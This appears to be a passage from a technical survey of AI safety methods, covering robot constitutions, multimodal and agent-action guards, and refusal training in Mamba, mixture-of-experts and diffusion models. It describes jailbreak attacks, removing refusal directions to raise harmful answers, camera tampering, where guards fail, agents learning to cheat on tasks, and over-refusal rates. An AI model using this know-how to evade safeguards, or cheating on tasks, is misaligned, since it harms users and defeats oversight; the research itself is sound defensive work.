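In a live demonstration, the checker correctly flagged using a knife on a hand, but it also flagged cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. In a separate test, one generated constitution caught harmful commands in all seven self-driving situations. Every command was harmful, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored just as well.

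Sermanet and colleagues warn that a constitution is useless if the robot can't trust its sensors. An attacker could give a text-only robot a bomb and tell it to deliver a cake, and a rule against harming people wouldn't help because the robot can't see what it is carrying. An attacker could also defeat a robot that uses images by tampering with its camera. The researchers propose a separate, protected safety module with trusted inputs that approves instructions before the robot's body carries them out, but they haven't built the full system. The module would also have to interpret genuine images correctly, which AI judges of answers about images often fail to do.

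The benchmark measures judgements about instructions, and the experiments don't train a robot's movements.

### Comparing cost and reach

| Approach | Main cost | Evidence of wider effect |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of good action in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | Weak, even on similar tests |
| The same with ethical reasoning | About 30 to 85 million tokens | Strong on similar tests, weaker on the broad assessment |
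| Ethical advice to users | 3 million tokens, plus careful rewriting by a capable model | Good on both |
| Constitution documents and stories | Up to hundreds of millions of tokens | Improved several kinds of test; survived harmlessness training |
| Unused tools and varied system prompts | Small changes to existing tasks | Small gain on honeypots |
| Impossible tasks that reward stopping | New training tasks; possible loss of usability | Less biased reasoning in simulated incidents |
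| DPO on agents' task records | About 20 GPU-hours per training configuration for small models | New tasks from the same benchmark; less helpful agents |
| Constitution in a robot's prompt | Extra processing for every check | Rules from pictures also helped on written injury scenarios |

For a developer with a finished chat model, ethical advice is the best training data to add first. It needs the least data and had the broadest measured effect for its size, although the evidence comes from one company and one main model. Most of the budget should go to writing good answers, since poorly written advice had almost no effect. Documents and stories make more sense for a company that trains its own base models and can afford the extra text.

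Neither chat data nor written principles can replace work on the agent's own training tasks. If those tasks reward cheating or pushing past obstacles, the model can learn to do so despite its constitution. Fixing exploitable tasks and adding tasks where the right answer is to stop takes more work than writing conversations, but it addresses the kind of failure that led to the PyPI incident.

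## Safety classifiers for images, audio and agent actions

A safety classifier, or guard, for text checks a conversation against a list of forbidden categories. Moving a guard to another medium changes what it judges, which categories the list needs and what evidence the guard requires.

| Medium | What the guard judges | Categories that a text policy usually lacks | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
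| Text | A message or conversation | – | The words |
| Images | A picture, alone or with a request | Nudity, gore, hateful symbols | The picture and any accompanying text |
| Audio | A recording | Gunfire, screams, a child's voice, a cloned voice | The sound as well as the words |
| Agent actions | One action, or everything the agent did | Wrong file, excessive permissions, missing clean-up | The user's request and the state of the computer |

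Many studies score guards with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall R (the share of harmful items that the guard flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

False alarms lower a guard's precision, and missed harm lowers its recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so a guard with a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.48 has an F1 of 0.59. With more than two labels, macro-F1 averages the F1 for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

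### Photographs and generated pictures

Developers trained many early image classifiers on photographs, then used them to filter AI-generated pictures. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested whether this worked. They labelled about 10,000 pictures, half from the web and half from a gallery of AI-generated images, using 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy. The F1 scores for sexual images were:

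| Classifier | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |

NSFW_Detector and NudeNet were trained only on real images, whereas MultiHeaded was trained on AI-generated images and did better on those. The mismatch between training and test images therefore probably explains much of the change in performance. Qu and colleagues examined the errors and found that AI-generated images more often had an artistic style or combined several small images in a grid.

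Some of the drop may reflect a disagreement about policy. The team labelled painted nudes by their content, regardless of style, but a classifier's developer might consistently choose to allow them. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a classifier with a near-perfect score on these labels would be reproducing some arbitrary choices.

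Newer guards are mostly vision-language models that take the policy as part of the prompt, as Llama Guard does for text. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEVISION*, trained an 8-billion-parameter guard this way and measured how often it chose the right category:

| Test set | SafeVision | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| VisionHarm-T (the team's own) | 92.0% | 83.4% |
| VisionHarm-C (the team's own) | 91.3% | 75.8% |
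| LlavaGuard | 79.5% | 65.8% |
| UnsafeBench | 71.4% | 70.3% |

About three quarters of the pictures in VisionHarm-C are AI-generated, so generated images no longer seem to be a major obstacle in themselves. But SafeVision's lead over GPT-4o, now an old model, nearly disappears on UnsafeBench. These accuracies also don't separate missed harm from false alarms. The gain in speed is clearer, since SafeVision takes 0.31 seconds per picture with an explanation and 0.07 without one, compared with 5.0 seconds for GPT-4o.

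A guard may also have to judge a picture together with a written request. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, built a 7-billion-parameter guard for text, images and pairs of the two. They trained it with GRPO on 87,000 examples divided almost equally among the three. The F1 scores, here out of 100, were:

| Guard | Text requests | Requests with an image | Images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
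| ProGuard 7B | 90.0 | 88.4 | 74.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 85.4 | 44.5 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 76.0 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |

Yu and colleagues attribute Llama Guard's drop to training data that consists mostly of text. ProGuard's own middle score is less impressive than it looks because it comes from BeaverTails-V, a dataset that also supplied training examples. Every request in that dataset is harmful, so the score hardly reflects false alarms. On images alone, ProGuard did no better than GPT-4o mini.

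ProGuard can also report a risk that the policy doesn't list, which is useful when a developer moves a guard to a medium with unfamiliar harms. During training, the team randomly deleted categories from the policy and rewarded the guard for recognising when no remaining category fitted and for naming the missing one. In tests with half the categories deleted, ProGuard's F1 score for recognising unlisted risks was between 57 and 68, compared with 15 to 43 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tended to put the harm in one of the listed categories.

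### Moderating the transcript or the sound

The simplest audio safety classifier transcribes a recording and passes the transcript to a text classifier, which loses everything except the words. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this loss on TikTok content by comparing a model that received a transcript with versions that received the sound directly. All of them also received the same contextual information about each item.

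The scores are PR-AUC, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A classifier that guessed at random would score about 0.12 on the sexual-content test and 0.08 on the violence test, because those are the shares of items in each test that broke the rules.

| Input and training | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Sound, main model frozen | 0.488 | 0.562 |
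| Sound, whole model trained | 0.554 | 0.580 |

Direct audio helped much more with sexual content than with violence, where the gain is small enough to be chance. Ye and colleagues say the evidence for sexual content often lies in tone and sounds other than words. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because transcription errors could also have hurt the model that used transcripts, and more than half of the gain for sexual content came only after the team trained the whole model.

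Better transcription doesn't reliably lead to better moderation either. With the same training budget, a version trained mainly to recognise speech had a lower error rate on a multilingual transcription test than one trained more on understanding audio (20.3% against 29.9%), but it scored lower on sexual content (0.459 against 0.565).

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) splits audio safety classification between two components. SoundGuard analyses the recording itself for sounds such as gunfire and for voice features, such as whether the voice belongs to a child or imitates a celebrity. ContentGuard transcribes the speech and classifies the text. Written rules then combine their scores. A rule might block a recording only if the scores for a child's voice and for sexual content both exceed their thresholds. An operator can change the rules without retraining either component.

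| Test | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own test: risky voices and words together | 83.2% | 35.7% | 28.9% |
| Own test: sounds without speech | 87.6% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| Own test: output of a commercial voice generator | 89.0% | 73.2% | 40.0% |
| Average of four outside tests | 87.6% | 83.6% | 82.3% |

AudioGuard's large lead in the first row depends on the scoring, which requires a guard to identify both the voice and the harmful content. The general models often recognised the harmful words but not the voice. Some may also have refused to name a speaker, since OpenAI trained GPT-4o to decline such requests. The team also built its tests from harmful recordings that ordinary transcript filters had missed. On the outside tests, AudioGuard led Gemini 3 by only four points.

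Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The full system's answer counts as correct only if its sound label is correct, so the full system can't score higher than SoundGuard alone. But its reported scores are higher on both sounds without speech (87.6% against 81.5%) and the voice-generator test (89.0% against 79.0%).

AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording, compared with 3.2 seconds for Gemini 3. Kang and colleagues ran AudioGuard on a local graphics processor but reached Gemini over the internet, so these times are a better measure of how long a user would wait than of how much computation each system needs.

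### Why an action needs more than a content label

A content label describes what a message is about, which is not enough to judge an agent's action. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder of invoices. A content guard would pass the command because it contains nothing violent, sexual or hateful. But whether the agent should run it depends on whether the user asked for the deletion, whether the user has the authority to delete the folder, and whether a backup exists. To judge the command, a guard needs access to the request, the relevant permissions and the state of the system.

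*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests guards that have some of this information. Each guard receives the user's request, a screenshot with a structured description of the screen, and the agent's proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task but harmless, or unsafe. People labelled 324 actions using the same information.

The hardest actions came from ordinary tasks where the researchers had changed the computer's contents but not the request. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contains history from other sites. Deleting everything would complete the task but also destroy records the user wanted to keep.

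Gemini 3 Pro was the best guard overall, with a macro-F1 of 0.80, and it made no mistakes on actions from unmodified tasks. On the 58 actions from modified tasks, the best macro-F1 for any guard was 0.48. This figure is imprecise because only six of the 58 actions are "unrelated", and they determine a third of the score. On accuracy, a steadier measure, the four guards scored between 43.1% and 56.9% on these 58 actions, while a guard that allowed everything would have scored 53.4%.

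Good results on other benchmarks did not reliably predict performance on OSGuard. DeAction, a guard with 84% reported accuracy on its own benchmark, was 58% accurate on the full set of 324 actions and detected only 21% of the unsafe ones.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also used Gemini 3 Pro to guard an agent through 45 modified tasks. When the guard blocked an action, the agent received an explanation and could try again up to twice. Without the guard, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent again completed 28 safely, completed 15 unsafely and was halted on two. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another unsafe run, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it.

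### Checking the reply or the tool call

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, compared two places to put a guard. A text check evaluates the agent's written reply and blocks the tool call if the reply fails. A tool-call check evaluates the proposed call, including its arguments, the user's request and the agent's reasoning. In a third version, the agent could revise its plan after a block. The researchers, whose company makes the guard, ran 400 scenarios with each of four models and measured the rate of unsafe tool calls:

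| Model | No guard | Text check | Tool-call check | Tool-call check with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.0% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.8% | 14.0% | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.6% | 8.8% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Average | 10.6% | 8.1% | 7.7% | 7.1% |

On average, the tool-call check did only slightly better than the text check, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.744). Claude's results explain why the difference was so small. According to Verma and colleagues, when Claude refuses in writing it usually makes no tool call either, so the text check benefits from Claude's own refusals. Across the other three models, the average rate fell from 11.5% to 10.0% with the text check and to 8.0% with the tool-call check. Developers have more reason to check tool calls if their model often makes calls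 that contradict its text.

False alarms were rare, at 2.0% for the text check, 2.2% for the tool-call check and 1.7% with revision. The guards also had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed. Unsafe calls remained common in system administration, falling only from 21.5% to 16.5% even when the agent could revise its plan.

### Harm from what an agent leaves undone

Each of these guards checks for something the agent shouldn't do. An agent can also cause harm by omission, for example by using a secret key legitimately but leaving it exposed afterwards. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unfulfilled obligation" for a required safety step that the agent hasn't taken.

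Among GLM-5.3 coding runs that produced a working program, GPT-5.6 Sol labeled 56.9% as leaving an obligation unfulfilled and 30.0% as containing a forbidden action. In a similar run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash added a "remember me" login that passed its tests. Each edit was acceptable on its own, but the server never rejected expired sessions, so an old login stayed valid.

The team then built a benchmark of 240 agent runs, half of which had unfulfilled obligations, and two engineers checked the labels. A guard had to list the missing steps.

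| Guard | Missing steps found | Complete and correct list | False alarms on runs with nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0% | 9.2% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.2% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 5.6% | 0.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ObligationGuard 8B | 57.5% | 21.7% | 10.8% |

Llama Guard reported nothing, so it raised no false alarms. It and Qwen3Guard were trained for a different task, so their scores mainly show that existing guards don't cover the detection of missing steps. Even the strongest general models found fewer than half of the missing steps. Across five of these models, recall fell from 58% when one step was missing to 24% when five were.

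The team trained its own model, ObligationGuard, on 40,000 agent runs written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which first planned the tasks and chose which steps the agent would omit. GPT-5.6 Sol also drafted the benchmark's labels and judged the guards' answers, which may favour a guard trained on its output. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of a sample of its judgements, so this bias probably doesn't explain all of ObligationGuard's lead.

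Feng and colleagues also used ObligationGuard to help a coding agent. When the agent tried to finish, they showed it the guard's list and let it continue. The agent then produced a solution that both worked and passed the security tests on 15.1% of 186 tasks, up from 6.5%, while the share of tasks with a working solution hardly changed. Simply asking the agent to recheck its work raised the 6.5% to 8.1%.

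### One guard or several

A company that handles text, pictures and sound could run a separate guard for each or one guard for all three. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that favours a single guard, in which the words "I want to fly" accompany a picture of a person on a rooftop. Separate guards would pass both, although together they suggest suicidal intent. Rules like AudioGuard's can combine labels, but only if someone has anticipated the combination and each part has a label, and a picture of a person on a rooftop normally has none.

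OmniGuard accepts text, images, video and audio, and returns a verdict, the categories involved and an explanation. Zhu and colleagues trained versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 210,000 examples, using explanations written by larger models. They report that the 7-billion-parameter version beat strong general models and specialised guards across 15 benchmarks.

A guard can accept every medium and still miss risks specific to one of them. One of OmniGuard's two audio-only tests consists of written requests converted to speech by the same process that produced training data, so a good score on it doesn't show that the guard can detect a scream or a child's voice. The guard's mixed-media training examples all paired images with text, so it has to generalise to combinations that include sound or video.

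Sharing one guard seems to reduce accuracy only modestly, at least for text and images. On written requests, ProGuard matched GuardReasoner 8B, a text-only guard, with an F1 of 90.0 against 89.8. It did somewhat worse on written replies, with 81.3 against 84.4.

Running several guards increases false alarms. If two guards each wrongly block 2% of harmless items and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block almost 4%. For agents, false alarms also add up over the steps of a task, even with a single guard. A guard that wrongly blocked 2% of actions would interrupt about 64% of harmless 50-step tasks at least once, so an agent needs a way to revise a blocked action and continue.

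Delay depends more on what the guards output than on how many there are, because separate guards can run at the same time, so that the user waits only for the slowest. Guards take longer when they also generate an explanation, as SafeVision's times show, and OmniGuard generates one for every verdict. A developer could limit explanations to flagged items.

For most products, small separate guards are the better default for risks that developers can name in a policy, such as nudity or gunfire, because they can test and replace each guard on its own. A joint guard is worth adding when users combine media in one request. Neither solves the problem of agent actions. When a program can check a condition directly, such as whether a required approval is present, a fixed rule is safer than a model's judgement, leaving the guard to handle cases that no rule covers.

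## Alignment in other language-model architectures

State-space models, mixtures of experts and diffusion language models compute differently from an ordinary transformer, but they still take in and produce text. They can therefore be trained on the same written refusals, and a guard that reads finished replies can be used with any of them. Problems arise with safety methods that depend on where in the network a model represents refusal, or on the order in which it writes its answer.

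### Refusal directions

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer calculates a new vector and adds it to the stream. To find a refusal direction, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model and compare its average activations:

$$u=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}$$

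Each μ is the average vector for one group of requests at a chosen layer, and the division gives u a length of one. Adding a multiple of u to the model's activations usually makes it refuse more, and removing the part of them that lies along u usually makes it refuse less. This kind of signal was weaker in most models when they had tools.

The name is slightly misleading because the formula compares harmful requests with harmless ones, not refusals with answers. The direction u may therefore partly reflect the model's recognition of harm. Researchers have to add or remove u to find out whether it affects refusals.

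### Carrying the direction into a state-space model

In place of attention, a Mamba model updates its running state h with each token x:

$$h_t=e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1}+\Delta_t B_t\,x_t$$

Here A is fixed after training, B_t determines what to store from the token, and the step size Δ_t controls how much the token changes the state. A safety tool built around attention cannot be used on such a model because the model has no attention.

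Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested whether Falcon-Mamba 7B nevertheless represents refusal in the same way as two transformers, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They ran the same prompts through a transformer and the Mamba model, collected the activations in matrices X_s and X_t, and found the rotation that best matched one to the other:

$$R=\arg\min_{R^\top R=I}\lVert RX_s-X_t\rVert$$

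The refusal direction may differ between two models, and a rotation can align the two directions without stretching or compressing the space. Bosco and Srinivasan rotated the transformer's refusal direction into the Mamba model, removed it there, and measured how often the model gave harmful answers to harmful requests. They repeated this with RWKV-6, another model without attention, and Zamba2, which combines Mamba layers with attention.

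| Model, and where the direction was removed | Source of direction | Harmful answers, unchanged model | Transferred direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

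Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction gave 41.5%, so the transferred directions worked about as well. The RWKV-6 result is weaker because removing a random direction also had a large effect, so only 22 points of the increase are specific to refusal. The researchers also had only one safety-trained version of the model to test.

They argue that a rotation can't create a refusal direction, so the models must share one. This constraint is looser than it sounds, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million adjustable angles, and fitting it on harmful and harmless prompts encourages it to line up the difference between the two groups. As a control, they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts. A harm detector carried over from the transformer then scored 0.33, compared with 1.00 for correctly matched prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a score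 below guessing suggests the mismatching paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, which would spoil any fit.

A better control left out one category of harm at a time when fitting both the detector and the rotation. On the hardest category, discrimination, the transferred detector scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own detector scored 0.78. The two detectors' scores rose and fell together across the eight categories, which would be harder to explain if the rotation had only matched the two groups of prompts it was fitted on.

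#### Where to measure the direction

A developer can measure activations in the residual stream, which is the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, or measure each layer's output before the model adds it to the stream. Bosco and Srinivasan compared these measurements by strengthening refusal in two models given a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. With the jailbreak alone, both models gave harmful answers to 98% of the requests.

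| Direction measured in | Direction added to | Falcon-Mamba, harmful answers | Mistral 7B, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New output | New output | 6% | 15% |
| New output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

Where the direction was measured mattered a great deal, but where it was added made little difference. At the strength that produced the 100% result, Falcon-Mamba's text broke down into repetition, which the automatic judge counted as harmful, so the result doesn't show that the model gave useful harmful answers. A direction measured in the residual stream can work at gentler settings, but the usable range is much narrower.

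Activations that reveal harm don't necessarily control refusal. A detector could detect harm from Falcon-Mamba's step size Δ with a score of 0.95, but replacing Δ with a constant left the refusal rate about the same (91.7% before and 95.8% after, on 24 prompts).

The researchers had to put every dimension of the activations on the same scale before fitting the rotation. When they fitted it on raw activations, large-scale dimensions dominated the fit, and removing the transferred direction barely changed the model's behaviour. Transferring a direction is most worthwhile when labels for the new model are scarce. With the same few labelled prompts and a 5% false-alarm rate, a transferred direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts in an unfamiliar category, compared with 62.8% for one estimated from scratch.

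#### A shared direction is not transferred training

Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2 had all learned to refuse before the experiment, and the rotation located that learned behavior. The results therefore don't show that safety training on a transformer carries over to a state-space model.

Codestral-Mamba, a coding model with little safety training, could represent harm but had not learned to refuse harmful requests. A detector using the model's activations separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but the model rarely refused. Bosco and Srinivasan tried to strengthen its refusal direction and found no setting that produced a coherent refusal.

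Even where steering worked, it was no better as a defence than sending a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fired. It is mainly useful for moving interpretability tools to a new architecture. Researchers could test method transfer directly by giving the same refusal training to a transformer and a state-space model with similar pretraining, then comparing their refusals.

### Does the router learn to avoid unsafe experts?

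In a mixture-of-experts model, ordinary safety training can change either the experts or the router. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that training often teaches the router to send harmful requests to experts that already refuse, while leaving the experts that produced the harmful answers largely unchanged.

Researchers used OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, to test whether fine-tuning repairs the experts themselves. They fine-tuned the whole model to refuse three kinds of jailbreak, then made it reuse the original model's expert choices while reading each prompt. If fine-tuning had repaired the experts, restoring the old choices should have had little effect on refusals.

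| Jailbreak | Harmless answers, original model | After full fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, with old routing | RASA, with old routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 96% |

Restoring the old routing removed much of the improvement from full fine-tuning, but between about a quarter and a half of it remained. Training had therefore also improved the experts, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the loss may come from a mismatch between the old routing and the fine-tuned experts, which had learned to work with the new routing.

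RASA, the proposed alternative, finds the experts that the model uses more often when a jailbreak succeeds than when it refuses the plain version of the same request. It freezes the router and trains only those experts to refuse. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to route the jailbreak like the plain request, alternating between the two stages. The old-routing test favours RASA because its experts learned with a frozen router that stayed close to the original.

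Two further tests support the choice of experts. Restoring the selected experts, about 10% to 15% of each layer, to their original weights cut the share of harmless answers from 100% to 31%, while restoring randomly chosen experts cut it only to 92%. Copying only the repaired experts into the original model raised the share from 10% to 74%.

Training fewer experts also limited over-refusal. On harmless requests that sound alarming, RASA raised Qwen3 30B's refusal rate from 5% to between 9% and 24%, while full fine-tuning raised it to between 50% and 97%.

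### Or does refusal happen inside experts chosen by topic?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, give a different account, in which the router mainly responds to a request's topic and the chosen experts determine whether the model refuses. They compared routing in three ways:

- They fed models a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request. The two shared 7.2 to 7.9 of the eight most-used experts in each layer, depending on the model. Refusals of different requests shared only 5.3 to 6.7.
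- They added an instruction to refuse to ordinary coding tasks, which left 7.0 of the eight experts the same. Switching from coding to translation, with the instruction in both, left 2.9.
- They rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with similar wording. This changed the routing less than half as much as switching to another request from the same group.

The last test is the weakest because it uses only seven pairs, and some rewrites change more than the intent. Even so, routing changed enough to suggest that harmful intent has some effect on it.

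The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhang and colleagues describe how finished models process requests, whereas Liang and colleagues describe the changes made by further safety training. A request's topic could determine most of the routing, and a small shift in routing could still affect whether the model refuses. In OLMoE, full fine-tuning changed the overall routing only slightly, yet reversing that change had a large effect. Averages over whole prompts could easily hide such a small change.

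The findings conflict if Zhang and colleagues' account is meant to cover all safety training, because restoring the old routing should then have made little difference. The main tests used different models, which might explain the conflict. Repeating the routing test on a single model, using its routing from before its original safety training, would help settle the question. Meanwhile, developers can run the routing test after any safety fine-tuning, and also use a method such as GSPO to keep reinforcement learning stable.

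### Why refusal training is often shallow

Once a left-to-right model has written "I can't help with", it is likely to complete the refusal. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains this pattern by examining how strongly training adjusts the model's prediction of each token.

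In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. The gradient with respect to that token's logit, its score before the final softmax, has size 1 − p. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model gives a 2% probability to the first token of a refusal and, several tokens into the refusal, 95% to the next one. The gradients have sizes 0.98 and 0.05, so the first is almost twenty times larger. Lyu and colleagues show that DPO has a similar bias toward the opening tokens.

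The proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few words but levelled off at around 0.5. At that level, the push from training is still half its maximum, so the theory is better at explaining why training favours early tokens than why it would leave later ones unchanged.

Shallow training suits left-to-right generation because the opening is always written first and shapes everything after it. A diffusion language model can fill in later words before the opening, or start with part of the answer already in place, so a refusal at the start won't necessarily influence the rest.

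*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared the word probabilities of two safety-trained versions of LLaDA with those of the base model as harmful answers were gradually filled in. The difference was large in the first few steps and then shrank quickly, whether the models filled in the answer from left to right, in order of confidence or at random.

### Training every position or the middle

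Jeung and colleagues' method, A2D, teaches the model to stop at any position. It takes a harmful answer, masks a random share of the words, and trains the model to predict the end-of-text marker in every masked position. On safe answers, including written refusals, the model learns to restore the original words. Leaving out a scaling factor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta(y_i^*\mid x,\,y_{\text{visible}})$$

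where M is the set of masked positions, y_visible is the rest of the answer, and y_i* is the end-of-text marker for a harmful answer and the original word for a safe one. Because the masked share ranges from almost nothing to the whole answer, the model practises stopping at every stage.

The team trained three models on 30,000 examples and measured the average success rate of five kinds of attack:

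| Added training | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 58.4% | 40.2% |
| Ordinary refusals | 51.5% | 49.6% | 36.4% |
| Safety preferences (VRPO) | 21.6% | 48.6% | 22.7% |
| A2D | 6.8% | 9.1% | 2.8% |

A2D also remained effective when the order of generation changed. Across five generation orders, one attack succeeded against LLaDA 71% to 77% of the time before A2D training and 9% to 23% afterwards. Accuracy on mathematics fell by about one or two points.

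A2D caused no refusals on XSTest, a set of short harmless requests that sound alarming. On 70 longer requests of this kind, it lowered the share that LLaDA answered from 55.7% to 47.1% but raised LLaDA 1.5's share from 45.7% to 54.3%. A2D also tends to produce empty or cut-off replies, so users don't learn why the model stopped. This is a step back from the explained refusals that Bai and colleagues wanted from constitutional training.

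Xie, Song and Luo (2025) found in *Where to Start Alignment?* that LLaDA mostly worked from left to right, as did Dream and another diffusion model, even though LLaDA can fill positions in any order. They also found that text in the middle of an answer affected LLaDA's safety more than the opening did, and was harder for an attacker to control.

Their method, MOSA, therefore trains a refusal into tokens 20 to 60. It takes a refusal sentence and a harmful sentence, finds the place in that window where each is most likely, and rewards the model for making the refusal more likely than the harmful sentence:

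$$R=\max_k\log p(s_{\text{refusal}}\text{ at }k)-\max_k\log p(s_{\text{harmful}}\text{ at }k)$$

A KL penalty limits other changes. The refusal ends with an end-of-text marker, so an answer that starts badly should at least stop early.

Xie and colleagues compared MOSA with the same training applied to the first tokens. On one benchmark, the average success rate across eight kinds of attack was 73% for the original LLaDA, 30% after training on the first tokens and 7% with MOSA. This is good evidence that position matters, because the data and training procedure were otherwise the same. Training on the first tokens also helped considerably, perhaps because the training data included many disguised harmful requests.

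MOSA's 7% and A2D's 6.8% attack success rates on LLaDA come from different attacks and judges, so they don't show that the methods are equally good. The evidence for A2D is broader, covering three models and five generation orders, whereas Xie and colleagues trained only LLaDA and relied on its tendency to generate text from left to right. A change in that order could weaken MOSA, and a short harmful answer could finish before token 20. MOSA was also weaker against requests whose purpose was hidden in a story or metaphor, where attacks succeeded up to about 15% of the time.

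MOSA's main advantage is that it needs little compute, since training took 12 minutes on two GPUs. But all the training requests were harmful, and the usefulness tests covered mathematics, general knowledge and coding, which would not reveal whether the model had started refusing harmless requests. For a model that may generate text in several orders, A2D is the safer choice.

### Moving preference training as a change in weights

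Some diffusion language models begin as autoregressive ones. Dream 7B comes from Qwen2.5 7B, for example, and SDAR 8B from Qwen3 8B, with the same number and size of layers. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AR-MAP*, used this shared origin to avoid the noisy ELBO estimates needed to run DPO on a diffusion model. They ran DPO on the autoregressive model, calculated how much each weight had changed, and added a multiple of that change to the diffusion model:

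$$W_{\text{new}}=W_{\text{diffusion}}+\gamma\,(W_{\text{AR, after DPO}}-W_{\text{AR}})$$

Suppose DPO raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.51, and the corresponding weight in the diffusion model is 0.80. With γ = 3, the new weight is 0.83.

To choose γ, the method tries increasing values on 4,096 preference pairs and checks how often the combined model favours the preferred answer more than the original diffusion model does. It stops increasing γ when this accuracy falls, then tries the value just below. The chosen values were between 2 and 4.

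| Model | Original | DPO on the diffusion model | AR-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDAR 8B | 57.09 | 66.73 | 72.23 |
| Dream 7B | 49.98 | 58.73 | 65.94 |

The scores are averages over six tests of helpfulness, truthfulness, instruction following and mathematics. VRPO, which reduces the noise in the ELBO estimates, scored 70.32 on SDAR, slightly below AR-MAP. Lin and colleagues used different training data for different goals, each with its own γ, so these averages don't show how well a single model would combine all the improvements.

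Lin and colleagues say the change needs scaling because converting the model to diffusion altered the weights far more than DPO did, leaving the preference signal as "negligible noise". Their results contradict the strong version of this claim. Even without scaling (γ = 1), SDAR's score on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, rose from 31.30 to 52.17, about half its gain with γ = 4. Too much scaling can also do serious damage. SDAR's score on GSM8K's mathematics problems fell from 90.79 with γ = 2 to 60.37 with γ = 3.

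AR-MAP shows that learned preferences can transfer between two ways of generating text when the models share their starting weights. None of its six tests measured refusals, so it doesn't show that refusals can transfer too. Refusals transferred from an autoregressive model might also be as shallow as the originals. A developer could check this by running A2D's safety tests on the combined model before and after adding A2D training.

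### What to keep, re-estimate and retrain

| Architecture | Keep | Re-estimate | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space model | Refusal data and the formula for the direction | The direction, from each layer's new output; the layers and strength for steering | Refusals, if the model rarely refuses |
| Mixture of experts | Refusal data and most experts | Which experts handle successful jailbreaks | Those experts, then the router |
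| Diffusion language model | Refusal data | The positions that training needs to cover | Refusals at every position, or at least beyond the opening |
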